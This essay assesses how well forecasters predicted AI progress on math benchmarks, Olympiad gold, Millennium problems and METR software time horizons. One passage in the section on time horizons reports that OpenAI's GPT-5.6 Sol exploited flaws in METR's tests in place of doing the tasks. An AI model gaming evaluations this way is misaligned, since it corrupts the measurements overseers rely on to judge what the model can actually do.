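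Size and better training explain more of the progress on MMLU. GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the version with 175 billion got 43.9%. Gopher was larger still, but the much smaller Chinchilla beat it by 7.6 percentage points because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. Steinhardt judged that GPT-4's score in 2023 came mostly from further scaling, without any special prompting.

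Steinhardt also estimated what caused the gain on MATH between 2022 and 2023. He credits about 11 percentage points to larger models, more data and a better balance between the two, and another 8 to training on worked solutions. He subtracts 1 because the new model had seen less specialised mathematics. These are guesses, since OpenAI published little about how it built GPT-4, but they suggest that neither computing power nor clever methods alone would have been enough to produce the gain.

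Forecasters' reluctance to extend a steep curve is clearest in their predictions of spending. XPT participants expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Some who gave low figures argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that growth could not continue for long. Developers have since spent more than that forecast on single models, years before 2030.

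The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* turns the forecasts into growth rates. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while the research group Epoch AI used a range of 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in about six and a half years at 11% annual growth and in thirteen months at 91%.

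Debate made the experts' spending forecasts worse. According to a commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post, who cites the tournament's report, the experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. It was reasonable for the experts to listen, since superforecasters have earned a reputation for accuracy on other subjects.

The low spending forecasts probably held down the XPT's forecasts for 2024, because someone who expects slow growth in spending will also expect slow growth in scores. They can't have caused the errors of 2021, which other people made in a different contest. There is also no good evidence that AI forecasters had always been too cautious. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. The analysis is cited in a review on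 the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

### Did the systems just learn the test?

The obvious objection is contamination, meaning that the systems had seen the answers in training. This objection is serious because the questions in both exams came from websites, and developers train language models on text from the web. The RAND review cites an experiment in which GPT-4 often correctly filled in missing answer options from MMLU questions.

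For memorisation alone to explain the surprise on MATH, Minerva would have needed to memorise 43% of the exam. This assumes that the true ability of the best system in June 2022 was the 12.7% that forecasters expected, and that memorised answers raised Minerva's score to 50.3%. For MMLU, the equivalent figure for Chinchilla is 24%. These estimates treat a system's total score as *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, where *c* is the share of answers it has memorised and *a* is the score it would get on the remaining questions.

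The figure for MATH is hard to believe. Earlier models had also been trained on large parts of the web and still scored under 7%, and Minerva had to produce each answer without options to choose from. The MMLU figure is harder to dismiss, because larger models memorise more and some of the exam's questions were certainly in circulation. But a model can recall the wording of a missing option without knowing which option is correct, and the experiment tested GPT-4, not Chinchilla. Contamination may well account for a few points on MMLU, but probably not for most of the surprise. AI systems have since won Olympiad gold on problems that were new when they attempted them.

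The objection that models were trained narrowly applies more to MATH than to MMLU. Google's researchers trained Minerva specifically on mathematics, so its score was weak evidence of ability in other subjects. GPT-4 took MMLU without special preparation, apart from five sample questions in each subject. The contest rules also banned training on the test questions, and in 2023 they excluded a MATH result about ten points higher than the official one because the researchers had used data that the rules didn't allow.

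People also disagreed about whether models should be allowed to use calculators or other programs. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023. Critics objected that a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which is not the skill the exam is meant to test. Excluding programs makes the comparison with the human volunteers fairer, since they worked by hand, but allowing programs makes more sense if the goal is to learn what AI can do in practice.

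Entrants were predicting the best score under the rules, and they knew that the questions were online and that developers would train for popular exams. A good forecast had to allow for both, so neither fact excuses the errors.

### The two exams today

AI has little room left to improve on either exam. The best MATH score by the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). A three-time Olympiad medallist scored 90%, although he sat only 20 problems and lost marks through arithmetic slips. The final Metaculus forecast was 95%, but people could update it until the day the question closed, so its accuracy is weak evidence of foresight. On MMLU, GPT-4 was already within four points of the estimated expert level in 2023.

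Once the best systems score 95% on an exam, it can no longer measure much progress, so researchers keep writing harder ones. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries in 17 languages. When it came out in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

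## Mathematics: from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a stricter test than MATH. Contestants have two sittings of four and a half hours to solve six problems, and they must write full proofs, not just final answers. The problems are new each July, so an AI system taking that year's test cannot have trained on them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Most forecasters had expected both events much later.

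### Olympiad gold

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The median domain expert expected gold in about 2030 and the median superforecaster in about 2035, so it came roughly five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. Bad luck could explain the experts' miss, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. It is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters, because a 2.3% chance is about one in 43 and their forecasts had also been too low on all three exam questions.

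Two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already argued in public about the same event. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought the future harder to predict. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled soon, and in November 2021 they chose whether an AI could win Olympiad gold. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance of gold in at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, provided that a capable system would count even if its makers kept it private.

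Christiano also calculated beforehand how the result should change the two forecasters' relative credibility. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's credibility should double relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano's should rise by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). An AI won gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. It was a modest win for Yudkowsky, who had also thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score on the question is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano.

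Christiano's narrower forecast did better. He gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the year's hardest problem, as identified by a rule fixed in advance. In 2025, both systems missed only that problem. He had written that a full win might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that gold without the hardest problem would raise it less.

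Some people who replied to Christiano thought both men's estimates were too low. One, a former Olympiad silver medallist, argued that software could already solve most geometry problems, so in a lucky year an AI would need to solve only two or three others. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. The medallist was right that gold was closer than it looked, but he imagined a set of specialised solvers, and the systems that won gold were general language models writing ordinary prose.

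Christiano's odds were close to the public Metaculus forecast in November 2021, which gave about an 8% chance by 2025 and a median of 2039. By March 2025 the median in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 2026, although that question only counts systems anyone can download. DeepMind had come within a point of gold in July 2024, which probably explains much of the change. Forecasters who kept revising were nearly right by the end, but the XPT forecasts were not updated after October 2022.

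### The Millennium Prize question

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, but a research problem may be beyond current methods. The best-known list of research problems is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, weeks after the Olympiad result, the organisers of LEAP, the standing expert panel, asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

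*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives cautious forecasts for the earlier years, although the 60% in its abstract looks bold. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2040 figures gives a 50% chance in about 2037.

The optimists pointed out that mathematics is verifiable and that DeepMind's chief executive had said in January that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The pessimists replied that a Millennium problem needs new concepts, not known techniques applied faster. Several noted that only one had been solved in 25 years. Others said the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays a prize, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible. That last argument is about the prize rules, so some of the low figures were not really forecasts of what AI could do.

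The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt was among the pessimists. In March 2025 he used social media to mock inflated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

By then AI was solving open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of this to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous question about points in the plane. In September OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released hundreds of results in one day.

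The Navier–Stokes result settled the LEAP question about a year after the panel answered it, and roughly eleven years before the date by which the experts had given even odds. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a solution later than it came. In October 2025, the median estimate of 61 people there for the next solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was July 2030, and they gave a 25% chance of one before March 2028.

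Even after the first solution, not everyone expected a second. Williams reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That estimate is easy to defend because it covered only a short period. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come in 2050, which was 24 years too late.

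### What the human contributed

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to any number stays as close to its expected value as possible. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, from 6 October to 16 November, and his own note is the main evidence of who did what. Maier (2026) summarises it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument derives from a method that Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, which involves counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many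 times at each of those points. A polynomial of a given degree can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so this limits the number of points.

Over the ordinary whole numbers, "zero many times over" has no obvious meaning, and the method had stalled there. The note credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it.

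Alpöge's part was still substantial. Claude had attempted the hypothesis at Anthropic in August and produced a related result but no proof. According to Quanta Magazine's account in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the November proof came out of repeated, expert-guided work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof with a less skilled guide. But the LEAP question required only substantial help, which one panellist took to mean a contribution that people probably could not have produced without AI. An idea that number theorists had not found in 167 years meets that standard.

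The contributions of people and AI were also hard to separate in the Navier–Stokes case. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They started from a method devised by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Simon Willison recounts that they made their breakthrough on 15 August and then learned that an OpenAI team was following a similar approach. The resulting dispute over credit matters little for the forecast, because both teams relied heavily on AI.

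### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, falls between the Olympiad and open research. Its problems have known answers, but most require graduate training. A quarter of the original problems are in Tier 1, at about the level of a hard Olympiad or undergraduate problem, half are in Tier 2, and a quarter are in Tier 3, which requires a specialist. Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of problems that would take an expert weeks or months.

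LEAP asked about the first three tiers, on which the best score shown to the panel was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more, according to Murphy and colleagues. By the end of 2025 the best score was already 40.7%, so in a few months AI had made more than a third of the gain the median expert expected over five years.

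When LEAP panellists explained their Millennium forecasts in 2025, several observed that AI systems solved fewer than 10% of Tier 4 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that had resisted every system, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Each problem had then been solved by at least one system, which is easier than one system solving them all in a single run. Even so, a system that can solve the last remaining problem in the hardest tier very probably scores above 75% on the easier three, so the experts' 2030 forecast was about four years too late.

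As with MATH, some answers may have leaked into training. The LEAP rules allow the organisers to adjust or throw out a score if they find evidence of this. The open problems address this concern better than any rule, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

### Why mathematics moved so fast

A computer can tell whether mathematical work is right, an advantage few other subjects share. When a problem has a definite answer, a program can mark responses, as it does on MATH. For proofs, mathematicians can use Lean, a language in which each step must follow from fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

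Such a checker lets developers train a model on its own attempts, a form of reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem and have it make, say, 64 attempts. The checker marks each one as right or wrong. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with other problems. Nobody has to write a worked solution for the model to copy. AlphaGo improved in a similar way by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

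The method needs problems of the right difficulty. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time, so it nearly always has a success to learn from. If its chance is one in 10,000, all 64 tries will fail more than 99% of the time, leaving the model nothing to learn from. But as it improves on the problems it can sometimes solve, it starts to solve harder ones often enough to learn from them too.

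One doubter on the LEAP panel had seen this difficulty. The panellist wrote that training of this kind needs problems that can be scored automatically, and that getting a model to surpass human experts might be a different problem from getting it to match them. That was a sensible worry in 2025, when many training problems came with answers that people had already worked out. Lean offers a way round it, because its kernel can check a model's proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. People still have to supply statements worth proving, or train a model to do so.

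Checking also makes it worthwhile to spend more computation when the system answers. Suppose it has a 1% chance of proving a statement in one attempt. In 500 attempts it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof, and the checker picks it out. Without a checker, about five good proofs would be lost among 495 bad ones. Google's Minerva had no such help on MATH and simply gave its most common answer, which works only when right answers are already common. (The arithmetic assumes that each attempt is independent. A system that lacks the key idea may fail all 500 times.)

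Long arguments benefit even more from checking. The Riemann proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, about 82 would be wrong, and the chance of having none wrong would be practically zero. A checker lets the system find a bad step at once and redo it before building on it. It is hard to imagine a 17-million-line proof without such checks.

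Formal verification also quickly settles whether a proof is correct. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct. Volunteers had rebuilt it from the code, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one, and run it through several independently written checkers. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft proof of about 940 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Four days later, mathematicians were still working through it, and readers using AI models had reported problems.

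Machine checking cannot explain all of the progress, because the 2025 Olympiad systems wrote prose proofs that people graded. Skills learned on checkable problems seem to have carried over to proofs that no program was checking. Money probably mattered too. Christiano noted in 2022 that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and a neglected field can advance suddenly when the richest laboratories take it up. OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little about how they trained their 2026 models for outsiders to tell how much each cause contributed.

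### Where the case may stop

Mathematical ability may not transfer well to subjects where nothing can check the work. Yudkowsky called the Riemann proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that AI can solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Results are uneven even within technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

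P versus NP, another Millennium problem, was still open in early December 2026. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most specialists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP).

Two leading specialists disagree about how near we are to a proof that P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

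The kernel could check a proof of P ≠ NP as readily as it checked the Riemann proof, so machine checking alone does not favour Aaronson or Fortnow. The outcome depends on whether AI systems can find partial successes to build on. They had Stepanov's method for the Riemann hypothesis, which already worked on a simpler version, but some of the best-known theorems about P versus NP show that whole families of methods cannot work, which supports Fortnow. In Aaronson's favour, an expert's failure to see an approach is weaker evidence than it used to be. Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between existing ones, and eight months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow attached a probability to a year, so their forecasts will be hard to score whatever happens.

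Looking only at famous successes also leaves out the failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI alone or by people with heavy AI help, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. Epoch AI's newest test fixes that number at 68 significant problems, all open in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean on a limited budget, and unsolved problems count against it.

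## Software work: forecasts one year ahead, 2025 and 2026

The XPT's participants and the LEAP panel underestimated AI at mathematics when forecasting several years ahead. Forecasting one year ahead should be easier, and anyone who did so in 2025 or 2026 had already seen AI beat the forecasts on MATH and MMLU. Software is a good test of whether forecasters had learned from this, because programs can mark much of the work, new scores appear every few weeks, and several groups recorded their forecasts.

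### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable human times. An AI agent then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined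 the same way and is shorter.

The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko (2025) noted when METR published its results. With those horizons, *k* is about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

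The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably need less time.

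### Seven months or four

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of their computing power they used for reinforcement learning.

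LEAP's organisers asked about this measure in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The experts' forecast implies 1.18 doublings in the remaining 255 days, or one about every seven months, which is METR's long-run average. Greenblatt's figure for 2025 would have given a forecast of 5.6 hours, and the tenfold yearly growth would have given 7.5.

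On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the growth in the record that the median expert expected by the end of December had happened in 18 days.

Choosing the long-run average was reasonable, because fast stretches often end and *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that this one would. But the panel's longer forecast is hard to defend on those grounds. The median expert expected AI to have an 80% chance of success on tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would need roughly three years. Nothing in METR's data since 2019 suggests a slowdown that sharp. The 2026 and 2030 medians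 need not come from the same person, and some panellists may have doubted that METR could measure eight-hour tasks, but many seem to have just picked a round year.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. (Faisal attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but the 2025 paper found seven months.) If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours and Astra's curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, twice what the LEAP panel expected for the end of the year.

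The panel had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter there points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that some AI could already solve. It still reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected, but a gain of four problems is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than the percentages make it seem.

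### How far to trust the horizon

The error bars on recent measurements are very wide. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the tests had become almost too easy for the model. Only 19 of the software engineering tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

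The human times for long tasks also rest on little data. When METR (2026) released the current version of its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

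Applying that factor to a horizon of 40 hours gives a range of 17 to 92 hours. It matters less for forecasting dates, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. It also affects the LEAP forecast very little, because an error of this kind would raise or lower the starting figure and the result together.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the earlier growth in horizons was therefore easy to achieve, but this doesn't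 explain the error in the LEAP forecast, which started from 1.5 hours, well above the 30-minute threshold.

Cheating has also made test results harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Counting those runs as failures may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting them as successes gives it credit for unwanted behavior.

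Very long tasks may also need a different measure. Cotra argues that a one-hour job such as fixing a single bug is nearly impossible to divide, whereas a month-long project usually breaks into pieces that different people can do at once. If most large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her METR colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team takes instead of one person, which would give a shorter and perhaps more accurate figure for jobs that divide easily.

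### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Half of the forecasters in the AI Digest survey thought that machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. The survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares with the results, were much closer than the LEAP panel's:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
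| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real faults in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

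The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, calls the forecasts "about right on benchmarks". That is fair on average, but two forecasts were close, two were clearly too low and one was too high. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

Some forecasters also had an advantage because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 275 answered after the announcement, so the accurate FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks.

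The forecasters' reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, some thought the test looked hard and did not extrapolate from the trend, and many expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores. On SWE-bench, they noted that companies tune their models for the test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with both points and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

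Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. The three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold. The same people expected public worry about technology to grow about three times as large as it did. General enthusiasm for AI cannot explain both errors, because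 they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much voters would care about it.

### The forecasts for 2026

The survey's organisers repeated it for 2026, asking for forecasts to the end of the year on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and other topics. It closed on 25 January. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published her own forecasts in the same month, and two of them can already be judged.

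The first concerned the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks into a single scale. The top score in January was 154, and scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, so Cotra forecast 169 for the end of December. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 months early, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The top score had therefore risen 20 points in ten months, compared with the 15 Cotra expected in a year. The forecast was too low, but only by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

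The second was METR's 50% horizon, which stood at about five hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she wrote in March that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The horizon reported in November, a work week, is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. METR may still measure a longer horizon for the models released in November. So far, her first forecast has been closer than her revised one, which suggests that a forecaster who has just been surprised can overreact to a single noisy measurement.

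Even forecasters who study these trends full-time have underestimated progress outside software. Another group of researchers measured how long a task AI can do without first writing out its reasoning, using puzzles and other problems. They fitted a trend to data up to April 2026, and their median forecast was about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, only months after that data ends.

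### AI 2027 as a test of fast forecasts

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. It is useful here because it put dates on intermediate steps. In the accompanying curve, time horizons grew faster than exponentially, so each doubling took less time than the one before.

tdko checked two of its predictions in August 2025. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the end of that month, and the best score was about 75%. It had stood near 64% when the scenario came out, so AI had made about half the expected gain. By the end of December it was still only 80.9%. The curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed 25 minutes, and the Mythos preview was still short of four hours in May 2026. Both milestones therefore came more than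 four months late, or haven't come at all.

tdko took the GPT-5 result as strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. That now seems too strong. Doubling times did shorten, from about seven months to less than four, only later and more gently than the scenario had them. The data can't yet show whether they will go on shortening or whether 2024 and 2025 brought a single change of pace.

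The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 at one point in 2025. In December 2025 the project replaced the scenario's forecasting model, and the new model's date for the full automation of coding was a few years later than the old one's. The project's leaders have kept revising their forecasts since then, and in recent updates they still expect very rapid change fairly soon.

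The project's staff did well in the AI Digest survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, 41st. They beat the median forecaster on Cybench and on public concern, but lost points by forecasting scores that were too high on RE-Bench or SWE-bench. Respondents whose median date for AGI was 2030 or earlier scored about the same as those with later dates, so expecting AGI soon made little difference by itself.

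### Test tasks and real jobs

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It therefore matters whether the test tasks resemble real work. METR says they are cleaner than most jobs. A program can score them, the instructions are complete, and the agent needs no colleagues. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks were used.

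OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the internal research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures imply a 50% horizon of two or three hours on real research, far below the work week that METR's tests suggest.

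*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that the famous extrapolations are misleading. Naam estimates METR-style 80% horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. The figures he compares imply that AI can do OpenAI's real tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks are no longer than about 12 minutes.

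Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests, but a researcher at OpenAI may ask for something that turns out not to work. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would make its 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. Correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to sixfold. The comparison also uses converted index scores rather than horizons that METR measured. Naam is probably right that real work is much harder for AI than the tests, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

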